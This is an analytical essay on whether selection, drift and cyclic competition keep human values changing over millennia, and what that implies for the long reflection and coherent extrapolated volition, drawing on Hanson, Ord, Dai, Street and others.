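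In a simple neutral model, each member of a new generation copies the value of a randomly chosen member of the last. If half the population holds some value, the value's share typically changes by √(0.25/*N*) in one generation, where *N* is the number of people. That is about 1.6 percentage points in a society of 1,000 people and 0.05 points in a society of a million. Chance could therefore have changed the values of small societies considerably, but random copying can't explain large swings in national opinion.

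Chance can still matter in a large modern society if a few people have most of the influence. If everyone copied one of 100 celebrities or teachers, the typical change would be 5 points per generation, however large the country was.

### From decades to millennia

Short studies are much better at detecting fast processes than slow ones. Suppose that the holders of a value leave 1% more successors in each generation, and that the value starts with 10% of the population. After 40 years, roughly the period that the World Values Survey covers, its share would be 10.14%. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about two points, which is too large to detect the change. Yet if the advantage lasted, the value would reach 90% of the population in about 11,000 years.

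Conversion could cancel the advantage, as in the earlier example of families, and a net loss of 1% of the holders' children per generation would be enough. To forecast the next 10,000 years, we would therefore need to know birth and conversion rates to within a fraction of a percent, and know that they would stay the same for about 400 generations. Birth rates have recently changed by far more than a fraction of a percent in a single generation.

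The surveys are good evidence that learning has changed values faster than natural selection over the past half century. They provide very little evidence about which would have the greater effect over thousands of years, because learning may push values one way in one century and back in the next, while the effects of a small advantage in births could keep accumulating. The spread of farming suggests that selection among societies can push ways of life in one direction for that long, though it is weaker evidence about values.

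## Whether selection ever brings values to rest

If 1% of a population held some value and left 1% more successors than everyone else in each generation, the value would reach 99% of the population in about 23,000 years and could then spread little further. Selection among a fixed set of values, under fixed conditions, usually ends this way. Strong selection is therefore not enough to make value change endless. For that, new values must keep appearing, conditions must keep changing, or competition must be cyclic, with each value losing to another.

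### How selection and chance settle

The standard description of selection is the replicator equation. If *x* is the share of the population that belongs to some type, π is that type's payoff (its success at reproducing or being copied), and π̄ is the average payoff, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(π − π̄)

A type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that the equation for this growth describes both births and one kind of imitation, in which people copy those who do better and are more likely to copy the more they expect to gain. What follows therefore applies to natural selection and to some biased transmission.

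If each type's payoff is fixed, the type with the highest payoff takes over. If payoffs depend on what other people do, a population of two types still always settles. Hofbauer and Sigmund's standard survey, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003), gives three possible outcomes, apart from the trivial case in which both types always do equally well: one type displaces the other, the two reach a stable mix, or the winner depends on the starting shares.

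As an example of the last outcome, suppose that two people who both follow custom A gain 2 from dealing with each other, two who both follow B gain 1, and a mixed pair gains nothing. A takes over if more than a third of people follow it at the start. Otherwise B does, although everyone would be better off with A.

Chance can also bring values to rest. In the neutral model from the previous section, where people copy at random, one value eventually takes over, and each value's probability of being the one that does equals its initial share. Starting from two equally common values, this takes about 1.4*N* generations on average in a population of *N* people. With 25-year generations, that is 35,000 years for a society of 1,000 and 35 million years for a society of a million, so a large population fixes on one value too slowly for chance to matter much.

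In both models, a value that has lost its last holder never returns. Real people can invent values or revive old ones from books, and even rare inventions prevent the neutral model from settling. *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (2011) tests the rule that about *y*√μ entries in a list of the *y* most popular items change at each update, where μ is the rate of invention. By this rule, if 1% of people invent something instead of copying, a top-ten list changes by about one entry per generation. Without invention, the list eventually stops changing. The rule is only approximate, and it fails in a model where people are replaced one at a time. Still, copying and invention are enough to cause endless change, so such change would not be evidence of selection.

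### Competition that runs in circles

With three types, selection can go on for ever without anything new. In rock, paper, scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Suppose that half of a population plays rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, and that a win pays +1, a loss −1 and a tie nothing. Their average payoffs against random opponents are:

- Rock: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
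- Paper: 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3
- Scissors: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

The population's average payoff is zero, so each type's payoff is also its advantage over the average. Paper spreads because rock is common. As paper becomes common, scissors start to do better, and their spread then helps rock.

What happens in the long run depends on the stakes. The table keeps the same starting shares and changes only the payoff for losing.

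| Payoff for losing | Rock's advantage | Paper's advantage | Scissors' advantage | Sum | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.105 | +0.245 | −0.105 | +0.035 | Shares settle at a third each |
| −1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | Shares circle for ever |
| −2 | −0.09 | +0.41 | −0.39 | −0.07 | Swings grow ever wider |

The sum is the growth rate of the product of the three shares, which is largest when the shares are equal. So the population moves towards an even mix when the sum is positive and away from it when the sum is negative. When losses are larger than gains, almost everyone eventually belongs to one type, then to the next, and each period of dominance lasts longer than the one before.

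With equal stakes, the product of the shares stays at 0.03, and each share moves between about 18% and 52%. If the unit of time is a 25-year generation, a full cycle takes nearly 300 years. Forty years of surveys would cover about a seventh of the cycle and could easily appear to show a steady trend.

The endless circle also assumes an infinitely large population. *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2006) shows that in a finite, well-mixed population, chance moves the shares from one circle to another until a type dies out. One of the remaining two then beats the other. The time this takes grows in proportion to the population, so it could be very long for billions of people but fairly short among a few hundred competing national cultures.

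Experiments with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* fit this result. One strain makes a poison that kills the second. The second outgrows the third, which resists the poison but grows more slowly as a result. The third outgrows the first. In a well-mixed flask, only one strain survived. According to *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014), all three survived when researchers arranged them on a Petri dish, where each strain met only its neighbours. All three also survived in mice that shared a cage, because bacteria could migrate from one mouse to another.

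Changing conditions don't necessarily keep such a contest going. In *Fixation properties of rock-paper-scissors games in fluctuating populations* (2019), random changes in how many individuals the environment can support gave the three types more equal chances of winning, but did not make them coexist longer.

Occasional conversion between types is more effective at sustaining cycles. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, found that when types sometimes turn into one another, even extremely rarely, the population can settle into a self-sustaining cycle. Frequent conversion stops the cycles. In one model that Szolnoki and colleagues describe, if types displace each other and fill empty places at a rate of 1, cycles persist only while each type turns into each of the others at a rate below 1/24. Above that rate, the population settles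 into an even mix.

### Whether values form such loops

In the discussion after his talk, Carlsmith suggested that competitiveness may have loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. He added that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. That example is slightly different, because the winner depends on the surroundings, whereas a true loop has no best type even when the surroundings stay the same. If he is right about loops, the locust-like values he fears might win for a while and then lose to something else.

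Traulsen and Hauert describe a cycle involving something close to a moral norm. People can contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone in their group, take from it without contributing, or stay out and live on a small fixed income. Free-riding is most profitable when most people contribute, but once most people free-ride, staying out becomes more profitable. When most people stay out, the remaining groups are so small that contributors get back more than they put in, and contributing spreads again. Behavioural experiments have found this cycle.

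If new types are rare and people always copy whoever does better, the population spends half its time with everyone staying out, a quarter with everyone contributing and a quarter with everyone free-riding. If the population can also include people who contribute and give up some of their own payoff to punish free riders, these punishers dominate for (*N* + 2)/(*N* + 8) of the time in a population of *N*, which is 94% for 100 people. When there are no free riders to punish, contributors who never punish do just as well as punishers, and may replace them by chance and let free riders return. Still, adding this one norm is enough to keep the population mostly settled, so new variants can end a cycle as well as start one.

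These are strategies in a simple game, and it is hard to show that whole systems of values form similar loops. But cycles can also arise without copying, when people adjust their behaviour to what others have done so far. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes a three-strategy game, devised by Lloyd Shapley, in which many different learning rules lead to a cycle.

Even endless cycles may be quite limited. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, studied contests in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, with any number of types. If there is a mix in which every type does equally well, almost every population returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Otherwise, some types disappear. Values that followed the first pattern would never come to rest but would keep returning close to old combinations,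 unlike the random walk in which Hanson saw no obvious limit to drift.

### New variants and moving targets

Values can keep changing if competitors keep producing something new. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst et al., 2014) summarises it as the idea that species must keep evolving because their enemies do, while their fitness on average stays the same.

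*How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* distinguishes two kinds of Red Queen dynamics. In one, parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which gives rare types an advantage until they become common themselves. The same few types can rise and fall in turn indefinitely. In the other, an arms race, new types keep arising and sweeping through the population.

Norms of trust could return to earlier forms or keep developing new ones. Swindlers might learn to fake whichever signs of honesty people rely on most, so that people go back to signs they had abandoned. Or people might keep inventing signs that nobody has faked yet.

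Change can also slow down without stopping. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (Nicholson and Sibani, 2016) models agents who reproduce and copy parts of one another's strategies. Each agent's success depends on the others around it. The simulated cultures went through stable periods in which the common patterns supported one another. Each period ended abruptly, and the periods grew longer. If, for example, the first lasted 1,000 years and each later one lasted twice as long as the one before, there would be about 10 periods in the first million years and only 10 more in the next billion. Someone living in a late period would have little reason to doubt that values had come to rest, even though they would change again.

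### Hanson's prediction as an end state

Hanson's forecast that our descendants will value having descendants implies that one kind of value change will end. Once minds want descendants for their own sake, there is no obvious reason for selection to replace that aim. The more concrete aims that serve it would keep changing, as descendants tried to please a mob in one century and a government in another. If "values" means only what minds want for its own sake, values would then have stopped changing, though the norms those minds hold each other to could keep changing forever.

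The argument for this end state seems to need a changing environment, because it relies on the abstract desire working better than habits when conditions vary. In a uniform and unchanging environment, well-tuned habits could work just as well and save their holders the effort of calculating. If conditions stopped changing before the abstract desire became dominant, selection might preserve a mix of particular desires instead. But competitors might still supply enough change themselves, since each is part of the others' environment.

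In a note on Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that an equilibrium in which maximising reproduction also serves other values "might itself drift away to support other values". Values would then settle much less completely than the original forecast suggests, because the concern for descendants would remain while the values accompanying it changed. A civilisation might value art for a million years because art helped its members multiply, then stop valuing it when something else worked better.

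### Technology, space and rivals

Assadi expects selection to settle practices only if technology stops advancing. Selection is too slow to settle them otherwise. A practice whose followers leave 10% more successors per generation takes about 96 generations, or 2,400 years, to grow from 1% of a population to 99%. If new technology changes which practice is best every 100 years, the practice grows only from 1% to about 1.5% before it loses its advantage.

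The same thing happens in the model in *Game-Changing Innovations*, where some inventions change how many people the environment can support. The stock of tools nearly always reaches a steady level between such inventions when they are rare, but hardly ever when they are frequent. Values may respond more slowly than tools, in which case they would reach a steady level even less often.

If values compete in circles, though, an end to new technology would not be enough to bring them to rest. The outcome would then depend on how closely the competitors are connected. In models where each competitor meets only its neighbours, all three types can survive for a very long time. But Szolnoki and colleagues report that with enough long-distance links, the swings in their numbers can grow so large that only one type is left. A global culture might therefore come to rest sooner than a world of separate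 societies, though possibly on a bad value.

Values can also come to rest if regions cut all contact with each other, because each region then has to settle by itself. Different regions may settle on different values, and competition would resume if they met. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem of uncontrolled competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

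| Technology | Contact among competitors | Form of competition | Likely long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops advancing | Close | No loops | One set of values, or a stable mix |
| Stops advancing | Close, with few competitors | Loops | Cycles until one set of values is left |
| Stops advancing | Mostly local | Loops | Very long cycles among the same values |
| Stops advancing | None between regions | Either | Regions settle separately, perhaps on different values |
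| Keeps changing what pays | Any | Either | Selection keeps starting again |

The table is based on the assumptions that nobody controls the competition and that people stop inventing new values when technology stops advancing. The second assumption is doubtful, because people can invent a new religion without new technology. If new values keep appearing, even the first case is at rest only until a new value can outcompete the existing ones.

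I think value change is more likely to slow down than to stop permanently or continue at today's pace. Technology probably can't keep transforming the selection pressures on values for a billion years, but it is hard to see what, short of a lock-in, would stop new values from appearing altogether.

### Rest by selection and rest by reflection

Values could also stop changing because people had thought about them for long enough. This stability is different from the kind selection produces, and values can have one without the other. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that whenever selection reaches a stable resting point, nobody could do better by switching strategies while everyone else stayed the same. Reflection reaches a resting point when people who learn more and think longer no longer want to change their values.

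In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selection can remove a value that people would probably choose to keep if they thought about it together. Suppose that helping someone raises their growth rate by 30 percentage points per generation and lowers the helper's by 10. If everyone helps, each person gains 20 points. But someone who never helps does 10 points better than someone who does, whatever the others do. A world of helpers is therefore unstable under selection in a well-mixed population. Helpers would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 92 generations, and everyone would end up worse off than before. Traulsen and Hauert list several things that can protect helpers, including reputation, repeated dealings and competition among groups, so helping need not disappear. Whether it does depends on how people meet and what they know about each other, not on whether helping is good.

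A world of minds that value only descendants might be stable under both selection and reflection, since those minds could reflect indefinitely and still approve of their aim. People who began reflecting from today's values might settle on something quite different, and a rival that never stopped to reflect could still grow faster than they do.

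## Whether an extrapolated target survives the argument

Hanson forecasts what people will value, whereas the long reflection and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition concern what people would value if they knew more and thought longer. A forecast doesn't answer that question. If insular farming groups with large families made up 90% of humanity in 2400, we would know what most people wanted then. But we would learn almost nothing about what people alive today would want on reflection, because the farmers would have become the majority by having children rather than by persuading others.

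So selection is a problem for an extrapolated target only if some further claim is true. Perhaps selection spoiled the values that reflection starts from, or would keep operating among the people who reflect. Reflection might need protection that nobody can give it, or the people who finish it might be outcompeted by others who never began. Even if none of these problems arose, someone would have to explain why reflection should start from the values of one particular date.

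### Starting values that selection produced

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argued that evolution has enormously influenced what people value. Her opponents are realists, who think some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them. Realists have to explain how evolution's influence relates to these independent truths. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values had ended up anywhere near the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could say instead that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. But a simpler explanation is that parents who cared about their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not caring for children is really good.

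Street concludes that antirealist views, on which value depends on our attitudes, fit this history better. Extrapolated volition doesn't need realism either. Fred's volition is whatever Fred would want under certain conditions, so there can be a fact about what it is even if there are no independent moral truths. Street's argument is a bigger problem for the long reflection, at least as some of its advocates describe it. In an interview quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill calls it a research project into what is actually of value. That sounds like an attempt to discover independent moral truths, and Street's dilemma casts doubt on whether people with our history could do so.

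Skarsaune's *Darwin and moral realism* defends realists against the dilemma by considering the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution brought us close to the truth without our having to perceive it, by making us seek pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, our values are badly mistaken, but realists always had to allow for that possibility. Either way, the dilemma gives them no new reason for doubt. This argument shows only that we could have been lucky. It also gives little support to values with no close link to pleasure or pain, such as loyalty or the wish to punish.

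In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what arguments like Street's mean for people who have to choose values for powerful AI systems. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it. Debunking arguments claim that natural selection has affected our values in the same way.

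The damage depends on how many values the argument covers. If it covers all of them, people have nothing left to correct their values with. They can't even decide to follow whatever the true moral theory turns out to be, since that decision also rests on a value judgement. Dale and Saad mention two narrower arguments, one that evolution undermines selfish values but not universal benevolence, and another that tribal tendencies lead people to favour their own species. People can use arguments like these when they reflect on their values. If they stop disregarding animals when they learn where that attitude came from, extrapolation is working as Yudkowsky intended.

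Dale and Saad doubt that antirealism fully protects moral beliefs from debunking arguments. Antirealists can compare morality to etiquette, where nobody worries that history has given us false beliefs, because our attitudes settle what good manners are. But someone may believe that wasting food is always wrong, for example, and be disposed to give up that rule after learning why people evolved to hold it. If what is right depends on what people would accept on reflection, the evolutionary facts are then evidence against the rule. This only changes the answer that reflection gives. Dale and Saad's other objection is more serious, because antirealism is itself a claim about how things are, and evolution may have distorted our judgement about that too.

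Selection can also distort the design of a procedure. If people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors, leaving out those minds' preferences would be suspicious. Evolution may also have favoured certain ideas of fairness because they helped groups cooperate, and those ideas influence which procedures look fair to us. It is hard to say where such corrections should stop. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject favouritism towards humans because that favouritism has tribal origins, and then also rejects people's special concern for friends and family. They suggest a parliamentary approach, in which rival moral views share influence over what the AI does.

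### Catchy ideas among people who reflect

Over thousands of years, views can spread among the people reflecting for reasons unrelated to merit, through biases too small for anyone to notice in a single lifetime. Suppose that 1% of people hold some view at the start of a 10,000-year reflection, and that the ratio of its holders to everyone else grows by 1% each generation because the view is fun to believe. After 400 generations, 35% of people hold it. If the ratio grows by 2% instead, about 97% do.

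*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that shelter would make this worse. In the past, people who badly misunderstood the world tended to lose wars, go bankrupt or fail at hunting. A safe and static society would remove those penalties, but ideas could still spread because they were enjoyable, made their holders look good or stigmatised doubters. The essay's main example is that political fashions took hold more firmly in universities than in private firms, which lose money if they ignore reality. That is a contested impression of one period, and profit is a poor test of moral views. Slave plantations made money, so the market did not weed out the belief that slavery was acceptable. The essay argues more convincingly that practical work trains people to think carefully, and that they can apply those habits to moral questions.

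MacAskill has proposed migration as a check, because people moving to a society is some evidence that it is better than the one they left. But the essay points out that a society might be slightly more pleasant because nobody there raises children, and survive only by taking in its neighbour's grown children. Migration would count in its favour, even though it couldn't exist without the society the migrants left. MacAskill also suggests that international rules might limit each country's population so that none could conquer the others. Once a popular country reached its limit, migration would no longer show how many people wanted to live there.

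The conditions of a long reflection could influence people's values even without catchy ideas. A reader of the essay argues that many committed altruists became altruists out of desperation about the state of the world. During a long reflection, most urgent problems would be solved or on hold, so fewer people might become so committed. The reader doesn't claim that this would be good or bad. If so, the reflection would produce people different from those who wanted it, partly because it was comfortable.

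Because Yudkowsky specifies that people "had grown up farther together", the extrapolation includes all of this. His safeguard, which lets people's extrapolated wishes decide what to leave out, is somewhat circular. If a creed spread by shaming doubters, people who had grown up under it might see nothing wrong with that, and so would not wish to exclude it. It would help to let people's present wishes rule out some kinds of influence before the extrapolation began, though earlier influences have shaped those wishes too.

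Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) argues that time alone won't be enough, because people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easily misled by flattery, hero worship and arguments that merely sound plausible. One reader of the essay adds that the order of learning matters, since everything you learn affects how you interpret what comes next. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy might reach different conclusions from someone who does the reverse. Yudkowsky similarly imagined educating Fred, a hunter-gatherer, for years until he could write the code for a friendly AI, and thought that different possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs.

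The same reader compares reflection to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. Someone works on it honestly for a century, then meets a hypnotist who makes them believe that the answer is 2 × 2, and they gratefully accept this as new information. Another reader replies that the comparison fails because a number has correct factors whatever anyone does, whereas on an antirealist view the right values may just be the ones the process produces. This reply seems too hasty, because people already distinguish between learning a fact and being hypnotised, and they would reject having their values changed by hypnosis. A process can therefore go wrong by their own standards, even if there are no others.

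An obvious test is to run the reflection more than once, in separate communities or simulations. How the runs differ determines what we could conclude if they agreed.

| What differs between the runs | What agreement would help to rule out |
|---|---|
| Only chance events | That luck decided the result |
| The order in which people learn things | That early lessons decided it |
| How people gain status and attention | That fashion or prestige decided it |
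| The values people start with | That the starting point decided it |

With ten equally likely conclusions, ten independent runs would all reach the same one by luck only once in a billion times. But a view with a 2% advantage in every run would probably win in all ten, so identical runs can't reveal a bias they share. Varying how people gain status would reveal some of those biases. No variation among human communities could reveal a mistake that every human mind is prone to, so Street's worry still applies to such mistakes.

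Yudkowsky used "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, and "muddle" for how far those wishes contradict each other. When either was too high, the machine was supposed to leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. This is a sensible precaution against luck and path dependence, but not against a catchy mistake, which could make the result look predictable and coherent.

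### Shelter from competition

Hanson's 2021 post against the long reflection is mostly about what it would take to keep everything else from changing in the meantime. Many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks this would amount to a world government. He also thinks people would get used to a world where they discuss but little changes, and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could then keep it going forever.

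Toby Ord, replying to Dai, called this a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill had proposed to ban every new technology until the reflection was over. They wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. Others have suggested allowing any change that people could reverse in principle, however difficult. Hanson answered that with enough money and coordination, perhaps nothing short of extinction is irreversible, so such a rule would forbid very little.

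Some defenders point out that most societies in history changed very slowly, so people can evidently live that way. But those societies had few new options to turn down. One critic asked whether anyone would fund research on Alzheimer's disease and then spend the next thousand years forbidding every treatment that extends life beyond 120. A long delay seems more realistic for projects that are very expensive and bring little personal benefit, such as settling other stars.

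Ord's milder version would be much easier to carry out, but it would protect values less. If people go on raising children, founding religions and competing for money, selection and drift will keep changing their values. A stricter version would prevent this but would require the powers that Hanson fears.

Ord is optimistic because he thinks humanity has made great moral progress over the past three thousand years without shelter or a formal plan. He thinks people should get there if they avoid traps that could leave them stuck and continue for long enough. Ideally this would take thousands of years, and he calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing a significant fraction of its future. Continuing the process makes sense if reasoning caused most of the moral progress. But if Hanson is right that argument played little part, the past three thousand years of change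 give no reason to expect that the next few thousand will bring people closer to what they would want on reflection.

Another problem is whether humanity can make itself safe first and reflect afterwards, as Ord proposes. Dai thinks that humanity can't be safe until it has corrected most of its flaws, because people might end reflection too early out of overconfidence or get stuck on a wrong answer. Becoming safe could also involve momentous choices, such as whether to create a permanent world authority, before people had worked out what it should protect. Ord concedes that his order is a simplification, but expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

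Hanson also doubts that thinking alone would teach people much. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Grace that for many things "you need to do them to learn about them". This is often true of ways of life. One of Dai's readers describes a student who is sure they want to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and finds in the first month of work that they hate it. More careful thought at 16 might not have helped. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* therefore recommends reflecting while the economy grows and people settle space, instead of beforehand.

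Ord's version would let people try out many new kinds of families, work and government during the reflection. But the hardest choices can't be tried out first. A civilisation that filled a galaxy with blissful minds couldn't easily reverse that choice, and the purpose of the reflection is to get such choices right. Settling space first would provide more experience, but people might make those choices before they had learned from it.

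A computed extrapolation would avoid many of these problems. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the target as what currently existing humans would want if, among other things, they knew everything the AI knew. A machine could work this out without anyone having to live through the process, so society would not have to wait for centuries, and differences in birth rates would have no time to alter the answer. An intermediate option is for people to reflect with improved cognitive abilities, which might shorten the wait. The Global Priorities Institute's definition of the long reflection, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), allows for this.

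Somebody would have to build a machine capable of this before anyone could use the reflection to decide whether to build one, but Dai and Ord both want the reflection to come before superintelligence. The machine would also have to predict how people would react to experiences that nobody has had. Yudkowsky admitted that social interaction is probably too complex to predict in full, and wanted the machine to rely only on the parts it could predict.

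He was also wary of conclusions that people today couldn't understand. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The machine would therefore give a long extrapolation more weight as a reason to prevent an action than as a reason to take one. That limits the harm a mistaken extrapolation could do, but also how much a correct one could achieve.

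### Finding the answer and losing anyway

By the time a community finishes reflecting and agrees on what it wants, it may own too little to bring it about. This would be a disaster for the community, but it wouldn't show that the community had reached the wrong conclusion.

Rivals could still affect what the community should aim for. People who knew all the relevant facts would know how strong their rivals were, and might prefer a secure compromise to a hopeless attempt at their ideal. In *An even deeper atheism*, an essay from January 2024, Carlsmith writes that goodness needs enough power to protect itself but doesn't have to rule everything. One reader adds that a smaller share of power isn't always a loss. Every new generation brings people who don't fully share our values and reduces our relative power, yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of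 8 billion. The reader allows that this might not be true if the newcomers were warlike or united against us.

If the people who want to reflect on their values lose out to competitors before they finish reflecting, they may never find out what they would have wanted, and then they can't bargain for it.

### The values of one date

Hanson told Grace that trying to control what our descendants value was neither feasible nor fair. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson compares descendants to children, whom we raise to be like us but also let choose some things for themselves. We decide who we want to become, and he sees no reason why our descendants shouldn't do the same.

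The LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov attacked an earlier statement of this view in *Value Deathism*. Hanson had written that it was "ok (if not ideal)" if our descendants' values differed from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. Nesov thinks people rationalize the loss of their values as they rationalize death. Because they believe death is almost impossible to avoid, they persuade themselves that it is desirable or that there is an afterlife. He argues that a future built on different values would be far worse by our own standards, and just as bad if the change were slow. He also argues that the difficulty of preventing this change doesn't make it any less bad.

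One reader objected that what is possible should influence what we want. Someone who learns that a circle can't be squared with ruler and compass should stop trying, and even stop wanting to. But people can give up an attempt and still mind that it failed. A dying patient, for example, can stop looking for a cure and still wish to live.

Another reader made the better objection that their present values include wanting future decisions to be made by people who have seen what the future is like and learned from it. A third gave the example of ancestors who disapproved of lending money at interest, but who would probably have changed their minds if they had seen how useful loans are in a modern economy. On this view, a target based on the values of one date could still leave most decisions to later generations. Nesov could accept that, since such changes come from learning things that our ancestors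 would have wanted to know. He and Hanson disagree about changes with other causes, such as selection and fashion.

For those changes, Hanson has to rely mainly on fairness. The comparison with children supports him only to a point, since parents who let a child choose a career still care whether the child grows up kind or cruel. Carlsmith also points out that influencing who will exist is different from brainwashing someone. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants to fill the world with paperclips. If you divert it towards a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't overridden Sally's wishes, because she never existed. The distinction is less clear in real life, where parents and schools shape people who already exist. Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with controlling future people's values, and says that wanting a good future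 doesn't require making today's opinions permanent.

In his later essay, Carlsmith shows where distrust of other people's values can lead. Suppose the future would be worthless if something very powerful optimised it for values even slightly different from yours. Other people's values differ from yours by at least that much, so you shouldn't trust them with the future. But your own values may change slightly if you read a book or fall in love, so you shouldn't trust yourself tomorrow, only yourself at this exact moment. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks one could avoid it by showing that people's values would become similar on reflection, but he calls this a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Classical and negative utilitarians, for instance, agree about most everyday cases, but classical utilitarians would ideally fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians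 would prefer it empty.

The same reasoning makes it hard to justify choosing this year over any other. A reader of Dai's essay proposed guarding against disastrous value change by ruling out any future that the people of 2026 would hate, but admitted that the same rule in an earlier civilisation might have made wives' obedience to their husbands permanent. Extrapolation is supposed to avoid this by starting from the values of a particular date without being stuck with their mistakes. Whether it would succeed depends on how much of the starting point survives the process.

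### The same procedure from 1700 and from today

Suppose we ran one procedure twice, starting first from the values people in England held in 1700 and then from the values they hold today. Both runs would use the same facts, the same amount of time and the same rules of discussion.

Some differences should disappear almost at once. English law in 1700 still punished witchcraft with death, but a judge who learned that there were no witches would have no reason to hang anyone for witchcraft. This is much like Fred learning which box contains the diamond. It is harder to guess what would happen to views about slavery, family or religion. Luck affects any single run, so suppose there were ten runs from each date, with the following invented results.

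| Conclusion | Runs from 1700 that reach it | Runs from today that reach it | What seems to decide the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should own another person | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Neither the date nor luck |
| Adults should obey their parents | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The date |
| The galaxy should hold as many people as possible | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Luck during the reflection |

Three centuries of change would have made no difference to the answer on slavery, so Hanson could be entirely right about what caused abolition without affecting the target. The agreement still wouldn't prove the conclusion true, because the two starting points share human nature and a good deal of culture, and somebody alive today designed the procedure. It would help to add runs from China in 1700 and from a truly alien mind, such as one that wants only paperclips. If even that mind came to oppose slavery,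 moral truths might be compelling to any mind, but it seems more likely that the designer had built the conclusion into the procedure.

If the date had no influence on the obedience results, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 900 times, given that ten of the twenty runs reached the conclusion. If the date does have an influence, there would be no single answer to what people would want on reflection, and anyone who asked would have to say which people and when. Yudkowsky's machine would probably not act on a question like this, because it requires strong agreement. But leaving the question open isn't neutral, because whatever changes values next will settle it, and that could be selection.

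Runs from the same date give answers about population size that differ as much as those from different dates. Choosing another year wouldn't help, because the procedure doesn't determine an answer. It would be better to keep the options open or divide the available space between the two views.

More reflection could make the date matter less or more. If each stage of reflection shrinks the gap between the two starting points by 20%, ten stages leave about a tenth of it. If each stage widens the gap by 5%, the gap is 63% larger after ten stages.

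Mowshowitz presumably expects most questions to turn out like slavery. Lantz reports that Mowshowitz told Hanson he would be mostly fine even with a civilisation that spread through the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson would expect many more results like the one on obedience, since his list of changes that people from the past would reject includes family and respect for elders. Nobody can run the full experiment, but a smaller version seems possible. Researchers could bring together people from countries that disagree about obedience, such as Australia and Pakistan, give them the same information and several years to discuss it, and measure whether their disagreement shrinks. This would test only a short period of reflection among living people, but neither side has even that much evidence now.

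### The idea, its reliability and its feasibility

Few of these challenges threaten the idea that a target exists. A debunking argument that covers every value does threaten it, mainly for people who want to use reflection to discover truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. The choice of date would also threaten it if most questions turned out like the one on obedience, because there would then be many targets and no obvious reason to prefer one.

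Narrower debunking arguments, catchy ideas, the order of learning and the lack of practical experience all give reasons to doubt that a particular community or machine would have a reliable procedure for finding what people would want on reflection. They don't show that there is nothing people would want on reflection.

Hanson's forecast bears most directly on the need for shelter and the danger of being outcompeted, which affect feasibility. Even if he is right about both, people might still have an answer to find but never get the chance to find it or act on it.

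The remedies conflict with each other. Strict shelter reduces selection but also removes much of the experience people learn from. A longer reflection gives people more time to correct their mistakes, but it also gives a 1% bias more generations to grow. Computing the answer avoids the wait but requires people to build an extremely powerful machine before they have reflected.
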